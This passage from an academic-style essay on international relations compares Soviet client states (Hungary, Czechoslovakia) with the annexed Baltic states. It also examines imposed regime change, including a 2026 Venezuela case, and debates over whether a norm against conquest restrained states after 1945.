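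| Legal basis for the troops | Treaty of May 1957 | Treaty of October 1968 |

### The Brezhnev Doctrine

In late September 1968 the Soviet party newspaper *Pravda* published a justification of the invasion, and on 12 November Brezhnev repeated its main idea in a speech to the Polish party congress. Western commentators called this idea the Brezhnev Doctrine, or the doctrine of limited sovereignty. Soviet officials disliked the second name because they insisted that they fully respected the sovereignty of every socialist country.

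They could say this because they defined sovereignty differently. In their view, it belonged to a country's working people, who had it only because they lived under socialism. Enemies at home or abroad who tried to restore capitalism were taking sovereignty away from the workers, and allied troops who stopped them were giving it back. They held that each country was free to find its own road to socialism, but that a decision that endangered socialism there would also endanger its neighbours and was therefore a matter for all the socialist states.

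The conclusion more or less follows if we accept the premises, but somebody has to judge when socialism is in danger, and the Soviet Union always did so itself. Dubček's government believed it was improving socialism, and most Czechoslovak communists seem to have agreed. The vague standard gave the final decision to the stronger state, as the Platt Amendment's demand for an adequate government had done in Cuba. Under the doctrine, a client was fully sovereign in its dealings with the West but not in its dealings with Moscow.

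The argument also had no basis in the UN Charter, since Article 2(4) protects the political independence of any state and makes no exception for socialist ones. It was not new either, as *Pravda* had warned in July 1956 that the Soviet party would not let respect for "national particularities" break up the socialist camp. Soviet leaders had already enforced this rule in Hungary when they stated it openly in 1968.

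Stating the limit probably helped to enforce it, because politicians in Warsaw or Budapest now had a fairly clear idea of what would bring in Soviet tanks and could avoid it without any order from Moscow. General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law on Poland in December 1981 and later said he did so to prevent a Soviet invasion. Records of Soviet discussions that month suggest that Soviet leaders had already decided against invading, though historians still argue about what Jaruzelski knew.

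### The UN's response

As a permanent member of the Security Council, the Soviet Union could block action against itself, and on 4 November 1956 it vetoed a resolution calling on it to withdraw from Hungary. The Council then passed the matter to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto but resolutions of this kind aren't binding. The same day the Assembly voted 50 to 8, with 15 abstentions, to call for Soviet withdrawal. In December it voted 55 to 8, with 13 abstentions, to condemn the Soviet Union for depriving Hungary of its liberty and independence.

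Békés finds that Britain and France wanted to move the debate on Hungary to the UN General Assembly earlier, to draw attention away from their attack on Egypt. The United States wanted to stop that attack first, so it delayed the move until 4 November, the day the Soviet army entered Budapest. A faster vote after that would hardly have saved Nagy, but a vote on 30 October, when the Soviet Presidium was undecided, might have carried more weight.

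Nagy's and Kádár's governments both claimed to speak for Hungary. Nagy asked the UN for help on 1 November. Three days later, Kádár's government told the secretary-general that Nagy's requests had no legal force and that it objected to any discussion of Hungary. It then refused to admit UN observers. A special committee of five member states interviewed 111 witnesses outside Hungary and reported in 1957 that the uprising had been spontaneous and that the Soviet Union had imposed Kádár's government by force.

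Every year until 1963, the Assembly took no decision on the credentials that Kádár's delegates presented to show they represented Hungary. It could have refused to seat the delegates, but it let them speak and vote, so the practical effect was small. Kádár still wanted the embarrassment to end. In 1962 the United States agreed to drop the question of Hungary at the UN after his government indicated that it would release political prisoners, and he declared a wide amnesty in March 1963. Withholding full acceptance did not remove the government, but it probably got some people out of prison.

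The UN did less about Czechoslovakia. The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning the invasion. Ten members voted for it, the Soviet Union and Hungary voted against, and three abstained. The Czechoslovak foreign minister, Jiří Hájek, spoke against the invasion at the Council on 24 August. Three days later, after the Moscow Protocol, Czechoslovakia asked the Council to drop the item from its agenda. The General Assembly never passed a resolution on the invasion. Nobody challenged the Czechoslovak delegation's credentials, because the government had not formally changed.

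Each country could thus use its UN seat to protest for a few days. Once Moscow controlled the government, it could use that seat to stop other states from protesting on the country's behalf.

### Why nobody reversed the interventions

No Western government seriously considered fighting for either country. Békés cites an American policy paper of July 1956, three months before the uprising, that ruled out political and military intervention in the Soviet satellites. During the crisis the United States forbade NATO forces to do anything that might seem provocative. Simmons reports in *Prague's Spring* that Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state in 1968, later said events inside the Warsaw Pact area were "never an issue of war and peace". Both countries had Soviet divisions on their soil or on their borders, and a war over either country could have become nuclear.

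Hungary and Czechoslovakia got no armed help from other governments, and victims of territorial seizures rarely do either. Other governments can at least refuse to recognise an annexation, but they had no comparable option here because the Soviet Union had claimed no land and founded no new state. They could object to Kádár or Husák, but most needed some contact with the two governments, and cutting it off would also have hurt Hungarians and Czechoslovaks. In 1975 the United States, Canada and nearly every European government signed the Helsinki Final Act alongside both men. The act promised respect for existing frontiers, which the Soviet Union had already left unchanged in both countries, and for each state's right to choose its political system.

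### What the Baltic states had lost

We can see what formal independence was still worth by comparing these two clients with countries that the Soviet Union annexed. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had been independent since 1918. In 1939 the Soviet Union pressed them into signing treaties that allowed Soviet bases. In June 1940 it sent in more troops and installed new governments, much as it later did in Hungary. But after elections with a single list of approved candidates, the new parliaments asked to join the Soviet Union, which annexed all three countries that August.

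The United States refused to recognise the annexation of the Baltic states, and many other governments never accepted it as lawful. Baltic diplomats kept working in Washington for half a century on behalf of states that no longer governed any territory. Fazal notes that Franklin Roosevelt took the matter seriously enough to risk delaying an alliance with the Soviet Union, which wanted its control of the Baltic states accepted as legitimate. Other governments disputed Soviet title in the Baltics, where Soviet control was most complete, but had no Soviet title to dispute in Hungary or Czechoslovakia.

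| | Hungary after 1956 | Czechoslovakia after 1968 | Baltic states under Soviet rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | Its own ministries, courts and currency | The same, reorganised as a federation in 1969 | Local ministries under Soviet ones, and the rouble |
| Language | Hungarian throughout public life | Czech and Slovak throughout public life | Local languages in schools and the arts, Russian in the army and much of industry |
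| Army | Its own, purged and under Warsaw Pact command | Its own, purged and under Warsaw Pact command | None; young men served in the Soviet army |
| Economic policy | Fairly wide room, which it used from 1968 | Some room, which it hardly used | Very little before the late 1980s |

The most lasting difference may have been in the population. In March 1949 alone, Soviet authorities deported about 90,000 people from the Baltic states to Siberia and other remote regions. Industry and the army also brought in large numbers of Russian speakers. Latvians fell from about three-quarters of Latvia's population before the war to 52 percent in the 1989 census, and the share of Estonians in Estonia fell from nearly nine in ten to just over six in ten. Lithuania had less immigration and changed much less. Nothing similar happened in Hungary or Czechoslovakia, because neither was part of the Soviet Union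 and Soviet citizens could not move there as they could within their own country.

Clients could also run their own economies, within limits. In 1968 Kádár introduced the New Economic Mechanism, which freed Hungarian firms from most compulsory production targets. Kramer thinks continued state ownership ruled out real prosperity, but Hungarians lived noticeably better than most people in the Soviet bloc. Hungary joined the International Monetary Fund in 1982. Husák had the same formal powers in Czechoslovakia but dropped most of its 1968 economic reforms. Legal independence made Hungary's reforms possible, but they also required a leader who wanted reform and whom Moscow trusted.

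Moscow could also use a client's statehood against other countries. Hungary's army took part in the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and its delegate voted with the Soviet Union at the Security Council. An invasion by five states looked more like a joint decision than an invasion by one would have. Estonia, with no army or foreign policy of its own, could not have given Moscow that kind of help.

### How control came back

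By 1989 Gorbachev had made clear that Soviet troops would not save communist governments in Eastern Europe. In Hungary, senior party officials began calling 1956 a popular uprising, and in June 1989 a huge crowd attended Nagy's reburial in Budapest. The party negotiated with the opposition and lost a free election in spring 1990. In Czechoslovakia, mass demonstrations ended the party's monopoly on power in November and December 1989. Dubček returned as chairman of the federal parliament, the post he had lost twenty years earlier.

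Both countries then used ordinary diplomacy to get Soviet troops out. Their foreign ministries signed withdrawal agreements with the Soviet Union in February and March 1990, and the last troops left in June 1991. The five states that had invaded Czechoslovakia denounced the invasion in December 1989 and repudiated the Brezhnev Doctrine. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991. No one died in fighting with Soviet forces in either country during the withdrawal, and no other government had to decide whether Hungary or Czechoslovakia was a state.

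The Baltic states had a harder time. Lithuania declared its independence restored in March 1990, and Moscow responded with an economic blockade. In January 1991 Soviet troops attacked the television tower in Vilnius, and 14 people died. Foreign governments that had refused for fifty years to recognise the Soviet annexation still hesitated to send ambassadors, because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev. Recognition followed quickly after hardliners failed to overthrow him in August 1991. The Soviet Union accepted the independence of all three states on 6 September, and they joined the UN eleven days later. Russian troops left Lithuania in 1993 and almost all of Estonia and Latvia in 1994, two to three years later than they left Hungary.

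Formal statehood may have made it easier for the client states to regain control. They already had borders, armies, currencies and embassies, so they only needed to change who gave the orders. The Baltic governments had to leave another state, which saw their departure as the start of its own break-up, and then build most of these institutions.

The other reading is that recovery depended on Moscow. Hungary had the same legal status from 1957 to 1989, and in those 32 years no Soviet division left against Moscow's wishes, so that status can't explain why change came when it did. The Malin notes support this view. For one day in October 1956 the Soviet leadership was prepared to let Hungary go, and Kramer sees a slender chance that the events of 1989 could have happened 33 years earlier. Hungary's legal position was the same the next day, when the Presidium changed its mind.

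These readings mostly explain different things. Soviet decisions explain why all five countries regained control within about two years of one another, while formal statehood better explains why Hungary and Czechoslovakia did so first and without bloodshed. Popular movements also mattered in all five. Fazal finds that nationalist resistance is an important predictor of whether a dead state comes back, and without the Baltic movements there would have been no governments in Vilnius, Riga and Tallinn for anyone to recognise.

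The comparison may still exaggerate how much statehood contributed. Moscow probably annexed the Baltic states and not Hungary partly because it valued them more. They had belonged to the Russian Empire and lay on the Baltic Sea close to Leningrad. A Soviet government would have been slower to give them up than Hungary even if it had left them nominally independent in 1940. But annexation itself seems to have made losing them more dangerous for Moscow, since Gorbachev could lose Hungary and remain president of the Soviet Union, while losing Lithuania encouraged other Soviet republics to leave.

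Even a disputed legal title to statehood seems to have helped a country gain recognition. After the August 1991 coup failed, Western governments restored relations with the Baltic states within days, treating them as countries that had never lawfully stopped existing. Ukraine declared independence on 24 August, but the United States did not recognise it until late December, when the Soviet Union was dissolving. Chechnya, which declared independence that autumn, was not a full Soviet republic and had no claim to earlier statehood that other governments accepted. No UN member recognised it, and Russian troops invaded in December 1994.

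## Whether replacing governments took the place of conquest

When the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, it installed a new government, though it could have annexed the country. Some scholars see this as part of a general pattern in which powerful states, once annexation became unacceptable, got what they wanted by changing other countries' governments. Political scientists use the term "imposed regime change" for cases where a foreign power replaces a state's government but leaves the state and its borders in place.

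Fazal makes the fullest case for this in *State Death*, which has a chapter on intervention after 1945. *Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine* (Fazal 2022) gives a short version. Fazal argues that buffer states were especially vulnerable because they lay between two rivals. The norm against conquest made annexation harder to get away with, but the rivals still had their reasons for wanting to control the buffer. Foreign powers therefore pursued "the same political aims via different means" and replaced the leaders of buffer states more often after 1945.

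If replacing governments took the place of conquest, the states that did it must have wanted something they would once have taken by annexation. An installed government must also give its patron much of what annexation would have. And other states must object less to a new government than to a new border, or the patron would gain nothing by switching. Kegley, Raymond and Hermann find growing support since the 1970s for making intervention more permissible, which is some evidence for this last condition. But that is too late to explain what the Soviet Union did in 1956.

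### What the counts show

If governments switched from annexation to imposed regime change, regime changes should have become more frequent as annexations became rarer. If regime changes instead stayed about as frequent as before, they would still make up a growing share of the cases in which strong states took control of weak ones. This would look like a switch even though governments had only given up annexation.

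Three political scientists have compiled the main lists. In *Catastrophic Success* (2021), Alexander Downes counts cases in which a foreign power removed another country's leader. Lindsey O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) covers American attempts at regime change during the Cold War, whether or not they succeeded. John Owen's *The Clash of Ideas in World Politics* (2010) covers uses of force to create, preserve or change another state's political institutions, so it leaves out operations that only replace a leader.

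| List | Period | What counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downes | 1816–2008 | Successful removals of a leader by a foreign power, by any state | 120 |
| O'Rourke | 1947–1989 | American attempts to replace a government, open or secret | 70 |
| Owen | 1510–2010 | Uses of force over another state's institutions, by any state | About 200 |

A case can appear on one list and not another. The failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 belongs on O'Rourke's list but not Downes's, because Fidel Castro stayed in power.

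Downes's list is the most useful for comparing the periods before and after 1945. The years from 1946 to 2008 make up about a third of the period it covers, so if regime changes had happened at a constant yearly rate, about 39 of the 120 would fall in those years. There were roughly twice as many states on average after 1945 as before, so if each state had faced a constant risk, the figure would be closer to 60. A rough count of the successful cases after 1945, from Iran in 1953 to Iraq in 2003, gives between 30 and 40. On that estimate, foreign powers removed governments about as often after 1945 as before, and the risk to any one government fell.

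This estimate is approximate, and the Second World War distorts it. Germany overthrew several European governments in 1940 and 1941, and the Allies then removed many of the replacements, which raises the earlier total. Without the war years, regime change would look more common in the later period relative to the earlier one. Even so, the estimate gives little sign of a large rise. Conquest attempts per year fell to about a third of their earlier level on Altman's totals, so the number of regime changes per conquest attempt may have roughly tripled without regime change becoming more common.

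O'Rourke counts 64 covert and six open attempts by the United States to replace foreign governments in 43 years, or about 1.6 a year. All the world's states together made slightly less than one conquest attempt a year after 1945. But O'Rourke's count begins in 1947, the year the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was created, so it can't show whether the United States had become more inclined to replace governments. Earlier covert operations are also harder to find, because fewer governments kept records of them and later opened those records.

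Owen's long list is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that replacing governments took the place of conquest. It shows three main waves. Catholic and Protestant rulers tried to impose their religion on each other's countries in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, monarchies and republics fought over forms of government after the French Revolution, and communists, fascists and liberal democrats did so in the twentieth century. The first two waves came when states could lawfully keep land they had won in war, and the third began around 1917. Owen attributes the pattern to ideological conflict that crosses borders, which gives a government reason to fear that a neighbour with rival institutions will encourage the government's opponents at home.

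Some events can also be counted as both state deaths and imposed regime changes. Fazal classes the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, although both would appear on almost any list of imposed regime changes. In his work on state survival, Douglas Lemke counts as state deaths some cases in which a group that already holds territory replaces a government. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, asks in a note on that work whether other regime changes should count as well. If a researcher counts the same event in both categories, the two totals will tend to rise and fall together regardless of what governments are doing.

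### Which states switched

If states switched from conquest to intervention, it should mainly have been powerful states that did so, because few governments can organise a coup abroad or keep an unpopular ally in office. The switch should not have reduced the smallest seizures, because a state that wants a reef does not need to replace the government that claims it. Altman finds that seizures of small, thinly populated places did not decline.

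Powerful states dominate Downes's list. World BEYOND War's *Overthrowing Governments Is a Giant Failure*, published by a campaign group that considers the list too selective, gives totals by country. Some operations involved several countries, so the 120 cases involve 153 interventions. The United States took part in 33, Britain and the Soviet Union in 16 each, Germany or Prussia in 14, France in 11 and Guatemala in eight. Those six countries account for almost two-thirds of the total.

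The United States did more than any other country to promote the norm against conquest, and it also overthrew the most governments. That fits the substitution claim, because a state that has given up annexation still needs a way to deal with hostile neighbours. But many of the American cases date from the early twentieth century. Guatemala's eight cases come mostly from the nineteenth-century wars among the new Central American republics, when presidents often tried to install allies in neighbouring countries. These small states faced no norm against conquest, and they seem to have replaced each other's governments because it was an easy way to remove an enemy.

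In 1954 the United States set out to replace the government of Guatemala. The elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, had taken unused land from the United Fruit Company, an American firm, to give to peasants, and American officials feared communist influence in his government. The CIA armed an exiled officer, Carlos Castillo Armas, who crossed the border from Honduras with a few hundred men. The force was too small to win, but radio broadcasts exaggerated its size and a few CIA aircraft bombed towns. Guatemalan officers, who also feared that American troops would follow if they beat it, refused to fight, and Árbenz resigned on 27 June. Castillo Armas soon became president and reversed most of the land reform.

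The United States' secret action in Guatemala probably did not replace an annexation, since it had never annexed a Central American republic. Earlier in the century it had landed marines in Central America and Cuba. In the 1930s, and again in the 1948 charter of the Organization of American States, it promised to stop intervening in its neighbours' affairs. The new rule against open intervention may well help explain why it acted secretly in Guatemala, but the rule against taking land probably made no difference.

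Cambodia is a much better case for Fazal. It lies between Vietnam and Thailand, which had competed over it for centuries. In the 1830s the Vietnamese emperor Minh Mạng put most of Cambodia under Vietnamese administrators while a Cambodian queen kept her title, until a revolt drove the Vietnamese out. Vietnam invaded again in December 1978, after repeated Cambodian attacks across the border, and overthrew the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement whose rule had killed well over a million Cambodians. This time Vietnam installed a separate Cambodian government under Heng Samrin. The two invasions involved the same neighbours and much the same strategic worry, but the second time Vietnam stopped well short of absorbing Cambodia.

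Leaving Cambodia's border alone did not protect Vietnam from the kind of non-recognition that an annexation would have brought. In September 1979 the UN General Assembly voted 71 to 35, with 34 abstentions, to let the Khmer Rouge's delegation keep Cambodia's seat. The ousted government held it, later in coalition with other opponents of Vietnam, until the peace settlement of the early 1990s. So a government that controlled almost none of the country, rather than the one that ran its ministries, spoke for Cambodia abroad. China and the United States wanted to punish Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and Vietnam's neighbours feared the precedent.

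In Panama, the United States gave up territory and replaced a government within about a decade. Under a 1977 treaty, it returned the Canal Zone, the land around the canal, in 1979 and promised to hand over the canal at the end of 1999. In December 1989, about 26,000 American troops overthrew Manuel Noriega, the military ruler, and installed Guillermo Endara, who had won that year's annulled election. The General Assembly condemned the invasion by 75 votes to 20, but nobody kept Endara's government out of the UN for long. The United States had also avoided annexing Panama in 1903, 42 years before the UN Charter, when it backed the country's secession from Colombia and obtained the Canal Zone from the new government. The later events look like a shift from conquest to replacing governments, but this earlier use of the method makes that reading less certain.

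### Venezuela in 2026

On 3 January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. Kurmanaev and Pager (2026) report in *Líder da Venezuela aposta em economia e diplomacia discreta* that in a December interview Rodríguez called the operation a transformative event, and that she was relying on the economy and quiet diplomacy to stay in power.

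The United States claimed no Venezuelan land and left much of Maduro's government in place. In October, The Rio Times' *Venezuela Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026* (2026) still listed Rodríguez and the generals among those in power. Downes sorts regime changes into those that only remove a leader, those that build new institutions and those that restore an earlier government. Venezuela belongs in the first group and would probably not appear on a list like Owen's.

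A patron that controls a country's money can leave most other offices to local people. In Venezuela, American control was strongest over oil, the source of most of the country's export earnings. The United States controlled Venezuelan oil sales, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Geopolitics Explained 2026* (2026). Similarly, in the Dominican Republic in 1905, American officials took over the customs houses and decided how much of the revenue the government could spend.

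The American government also seemed to decide when Venezuelans would vote. In September, *Sin elecciones a la vista* (Rey Maté, 2026) reported that it still considered the country unready for elections, more than eight months after Maduro's capture. On 9 November President Trump said that the United States was totally in charge of Venezuela and that elections would take place at some point, but he gave no date (Mendoza, 2026, *Trump Says US Is in Charge of Venezuela*).

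A president's boast is weak evidence of control. Rodríguez also had her own reasons to delay an election that the opposition might win, so the delay doesn't show that she was obeying an order. TIME's *How Delcy Rodríguez Went From Maduro Loyalist to Trump Proxy* (2026) calls her a proxy in its headline, but a better test of control would be whether she carried out an important decision that Washington opposed.

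An American warning to the opposition is stronger evidence. *US Warns Venezuela Opposition on Oil Deals* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that in early December White House officials told María Corina Machado, the main opposition leader, not to disturb American oil deals. A Pentagon office held 35 percent of the largest venture. The warning concerned what a future Venezuelan government might do, even if it had won an election. Venezuelans still commanded the army and ran the ministries, so the country was far from another Manchukuo. But its government apparently could not sell its own oil without American consent, and its leader had taken office because American soldiers removed her predecessor. By the end of 2026 it was reasonable to call Venezuela a client state.

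### Whether installed governments obey

No dataset gives the share of installed governments that do what their patrons want. Researchers instead measure outcomes that are easier to observe, such as whether the new leader survives, civil war breaks out or the two countries come into conflict again, and the results are mostly discouraging for patrons.

Of the 64 covert American operations on O'Rourke's list, 25, or 39 percent, brought an American-backed government to power. According to PRIO's summary of Downes's finding, foreign powers that remove a leader tend to succeed early and then face long-term difficulty, with Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya as typical examples.

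Downes attributes this to the new leader's need to satisfy both the foreign government that installed them and the people they govern. The two "typically want different things", according to George Washington University's summary of the book, so pleasing one alienates the other. Suppose the patron wants a military base and most of the public does not. If the leader grants it, the opposition can call them a foreign agent, and a coup or revolt becomes more likely. If the leader refuses, the patron has spent money and lives on a government that behaves much like the last one, and may look for a replacement.

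Hamid Karzai, whom the United States helped into power in Afghanistan after 2001, depended on American troops and money but increasingly condemned American air strikes and night raids, which Afghans hated. In 2013 he refused to sign an agreement that would let American troops stay after 2014, although a national assembly had endorsed it. His successor signed it the day after taking office. Karzai could refuse partly because he was about to leave office and partly because the United States could not easily replace him without wrecking the state it had built.

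A patron can help protect a client leader from the public by keeping troops in the country, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary and Czechoslovakia. But a garrison costs money and reminds the public that a foreign power put the leader in office. It also brings the patron closer to the burdens of annexation, which ruling through a client was supposed to avoid.

Some patrons do get what they most want. E-IR, an international relations website, points out that imposed regime change has effectively removed military threats from other states, most notably Germany, Japan and Italy after 1945. Those countries had lost a world war and foreign armies occupied them for years, so they aren't a good guide to what a small covert operation can achieve. A reviewer for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, accepts a related argument by Downes and Jonathan Monten. Their evidence, which also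 goes back to 1816, suggests that imposing a new leader rarely leads to democracy, and that even a determined effort to build democratic institutions needs favourable conditions in the country.

Comparisons like these have a selection problem. Foreign powers usually overthrow governments in countries that are already unstable or hostile, and many of those countries would have had coups or civil wars anyway. Guatemala's civil war lasted from 1960 to 1996. The 1954 coup against Árbenz closed off peaceful reform and very probably made the war more likely, but nobody can know what would have happened if he had finished his term.

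How much a patron minds disobedience also depends on what it asked for. If it wanted only to keep a country out of a rival's alliance, it may tolerate a leader who disobeys on everything else. Kádár experimented with the Hungarian economy for two decades but never challenged the country's membership in the Warsaw Pact, which mattered most to Moscow. In Panama, Endara's successors declined to let American bases stay beyond 1999, and the United States left. By then Noriega was in an American prison and the Cold War was over, so Washington had little reason to insist.

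### Nationalism and older habits

A rival explanation is that governments stopped annexing populated countries because the inhabitants had become much harder to rule. By the middle of the twentieth century, people in most countries could read, belonged to parties or unions, and saw themselves as a nation with a right to its own state. France considered Algeria part of France and still lost it in 1962, after a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people. Other governments therefore had good reason to avoid annexing populated territory, even if the UN Charter had not prohibited conquest.

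Nationalism also explains why patrons want local people in the visible offices, as Japan did in Manchukuo. It fits the seizures that continued, such as those of reefs, which have no inhabitants to resist. It does not explain as well why states left places independent when a small or divided population would have put up little resistance to annexation. Grenada had about 100,000 people when the United States invaded it in 1983 and overthrew its government. American troops could have held the island easily, so nationalism was not the only restraint. Annexation would have drawn a great deal of criticism, but the most likely reason Washington left Grenada independent is that it had no use for the island as a possession.

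Other changes came at about the same time as the norm. Fazal notes that trade gave states access to other countries' resources without conquest, and that the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed for changing regimes while preserving borders. Nuclear weapons gave both countries another reason to avoid a direct war. Even without the norm, each of these changes would have discouraged states from annexing territory after 1945, but not from controlling a neighbour's government.

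Great powers were also installing governments long before 1945. Austria restored an absolute king in Naples in 1821, France did the same in Spain in 1823, and in 1864 a French army put an Austrian archduke, Maximilian, on a new Mexican throne. France could hardly have annexed Spain without alarming every other great power, and Mexico was too large and distant to rule directly. Statesmen had reasons to leave borders alone more than a century before the UN Charter, and these reasons may account for much of the effect credited to the norm in the substitution claim.

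The Soviet Union used both annexation and client government in two neighbouring countries well before the UN Charter could have influenced its choice. Mongolia and Tuva, a small mountainous territory to its north-west, both lay between the Soviet Union and China, and both became Soviet clients in the early 1920s. The Soviet Union annexed Tuva in October 1944 but kept Mongolia as a separate state, which joined the United Nations in 1961. The same rules applied to both, so something else must have decided the outcomes, probably Mongolia's much greater size and the trouble that annexing it would have caused with China.

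## What the norm restrained

The Soviet Union annexed Tuva but not Mongolia under the same international rules, so a state can have its own reasons for leaving a neighbour's borders alone. This makes it hard to say why conquest declined after 1945. Zacher and Fazal credit a rule against taking territory. Altman thinks states became less willing to start wars and so limited conquest to what they could take without one. In *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, O'Mahoney (2024) argues that war itself stopped being an acceptable way to settle disputes.

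The disagreement matters most for states that can't defend themselves. A rule against taking territory should protect them as much as any other state, but an attacker that only wants to avoid a war has little reason to spare them.

### A rule against conquest

If Zacher and Fazal are right, conquest should have declined when states adopted the norm, and partly because of it. The small seizures that continued should be exceptions, not signs that the norm failed.

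The share of territorial conflicts in which land changed hands fell only after 1945, which fits the timing of the norm well. In Zacher's breakdown by period, which Goettlich reproduces, land changed hands in 20 of 25 conflicts between 1815 and 1917, and in 16 of 18 between 1918 and 1945. The drop after 1945 is smaller in Altman's recount.

It is harder to show that the rule caused the fall. According to Fazal, some governments comply because they have no territorial ambitions or find conquest inconceivable, and others because they want stable borders or fear punishment. But a government with no territorial ambitions would leave its neighbours alone without any rule. *Holding the World Together?* (Schultz 2025) describes changes that reduced governments' desire for land, such as industrial economies that depend less on territory. According to many of the studies that Methfessel (2025) reviews,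 the leaders of new African states wanted to keep the borders they had inherited. Almost any of them could have lost land if those borders had been questioned. Such motives made the rule popular, but they would also have prevented some conquests without it.

Victors' decisions about captured land are better evidence, because the victors had already fought the war and could often have kept their gains. India defeated Pakistan in December 1971, and the next year it agreed to return the land it had taken across their recognised border. In disputed Kashmir, each side kept what it held. In 1978 Uganda's ruler, Idi Amin, announced the annexation of a strip of Tanzania. The Tanzanian army drove his troops out, captured the Ugandan capital and overthrew him, but Tanzania took no Ugandan land. A reluctance to start wars can't explain either country's decision. The difficulty of ruling a hostile population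 might explain them, although much of the land India returned was thinly populated desert.

O'Mahoney also cites Cameron Brown's research on peace accords that followed the capture of territory. Before 1919, fewer than 5 percent of these accords restored the pre-war borders, but after 1970 more than 90 percent did. These figures probably exaggerate the change, because a victor that means to keep land may now sign no accord at all. In 1967, Israel took the Sinai peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria. Its 1979 treaty with Egypt returned the Sinai and counts as a restoration, but Israel and Syria never signed a peace treaty, so the Golan Heights do not appear in the figures.

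The claim that small seizures are exceptions is the weakest part of the case for the norm, since they make up nearly all the attempts Altman counts after 1945. Fazal has partly conceded the point. *what's the difference?* (2022) quotes Fazal as saying that attempts to take specific territory have not declined as violent state death has, though successful attempts have declined. Defenders of the norm can reply that it reduced governments' ambitions, so that a government that would once have taken a province now takes a reef. But they would need to show that the governments now taking reefs once wanted provinces, and in most of these disputes neither side had ever claimed more than the reef or the border strip.

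The wording of the rule may matter too. *Territorial Integrity Treaties and Armed Conflict over Territory*, a later paper by Paul Hensel and his colleagues, uses treaties from the past two centuries to measure the norm's strength. General guarantees of territorial integrity were associated with less conflict over territory, but treaties that banned only taking territory by force were associated with more. States may sign the narrower kind where they already expect conflict, so this doesn't show that such treaties cause it. The paper also finds that pressure from other states that had accepted the norm had more effect than the treaties themselves.

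### A reluctance to start wars

Altman finds that attempts to seize whole states fell soon after 1945, but seizures of inhabited and defended land fell only around the 1980s, and seizures of empty land have not fallen. Zacher's norm makes no exception for empty land, so if governments were following it, seizures of empty and inhabited places should both have become rarer at about the same time.

Before 1980, 28 percent of conquest attempts targeted places where nobody lived, compared with 60 percent afterwards. The share aimed at undefended places rose from 31 to 60 percent. Both shares could rise without any increase in the number of attempts on such places. Suppose the earlier period had 100 attempts, 28 of them on empty land. If the later period also had 28 attempts on empty land, and these made up 60 percent of the total, there would be about 47 attempts in all, and the number on inhabited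 land would have fallen from 72 to about 19.

Altman infers that leaders gave up the kinds of conquest most likely to start a war and kept the kind least likely to start one. He doesn't deny that norms matter. O'Mahoney says Altman would speak of a norm against aggression instead of a norm against conquest.

Defenders of the older view can reasonably reply that if most governments rank violations as Fazal does, a norm that gradually grew stronger would have eliminated the worst ones first. Seizing populated land is both a more serious violation and more dangerous for the attacker, so it is hard to tell from the timing whether the seriousness or the danger deterred attackers.

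We can learn more from cases where a large seizure would have carried little military risk. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, so if only the risk of war restrained its neighbours, it should have been an inviting target for a large conquest. In October 2010 Nicaraguan troops occupied part of its territory, but they took only about three square kilometres of uninhabited wetland near the mouth of the San Juan River. Costa Rica sent police to the area and took the case to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in its favour in 2015. Since there was no Costa Rican army to fear, respect for the border may have kept the seizure small, but Nicaragua could also have feared the United States or simply not wanted any more of Costa Rica.

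States also may not have become more reluctant to start wars. O'Mahoney cites work by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller that finds no steady long-run fall in the rate at which states start conflicts. Altman can answer that his explanation requires only that states be reluctant to fight over territory, and the shift towards undefended places supports that. But this narrower claim is closer to what Zacher and Fazal believe. Fazal says that even powerful states obey the norm partly because they know territorial disputes have been a major cause of war. A government that avoids conquest for this reason is both following the norm and avoiding war.

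Altman accepts that nearly all governments affirm the norm, but he doubts that it stops them from doing things they badly want to do. An attacker can easily deny a seizure or hold a referendum once its troops are in place. These gestures show that the attacker cares what other governments think, but they do not give the victim its land back.

### When war stopped conferring rights

O'Mahoney takes these gestures much more seriously. After Frederick II of Prussia won battles against Austria, a 1742 treaty gave him rights over Silesia, a rich Austrian province. The Austrian ruler, Maria Theresa, fought again to get it back, but she treated the transfer as a fact. When Israel defeated Egypt, Syria and Jordan in 1967, it gained control of large territories but no accepted right to them. O'Mahoney thinks the difference between these cases explains several changes in war that other scholars have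 studied separately.

The norm restrained what governments call their wars. O'Mahoney argues that states relabel their wars because war is prohibited. About 65 percent of nineteenth-century wars began with a declaration, compared with 9 percent after 1945, or none on a stricter count. Instead, 47 percent of the states that fought wars after 1945 asked the Security Council for authorisation or formally reported that they were acting in self-defence. India presented its seizure of Goa in 1961 as the end of a colony, and most governments soon accepted it. Argentina made the same argument about the Falklands in 1982, without success.

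States also chose actions that looked less like wars of conquest, a choice O'Mahoney calls displacement. We should expect small seizures on this account, and the shift towards empty, undefended land supports the theory. A state that takes an uninhabited reef can say there was no war. It also needs less help from others to profit from the reef than from a city, which depends on trade, travel and investment.

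Other governments refused to treat the results of war as lawful. O'Mahoney finds 21 cases between 1932 and 2014 in which they considered withholding recognition, and they persistently withheld it in ten. Zacher counted Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus as evidence against the norm. O'Mahoney replies that the refusal to recognise the state in northern Cyprus is one of the norm's effects. That state can't trade directly with the European Union, for example. This partly answers Altman's doubt, because non-recognition has caused real hardship for decades. But much of that hardship falls on Turkish Cypriots, and the Turkish army is still in the north.

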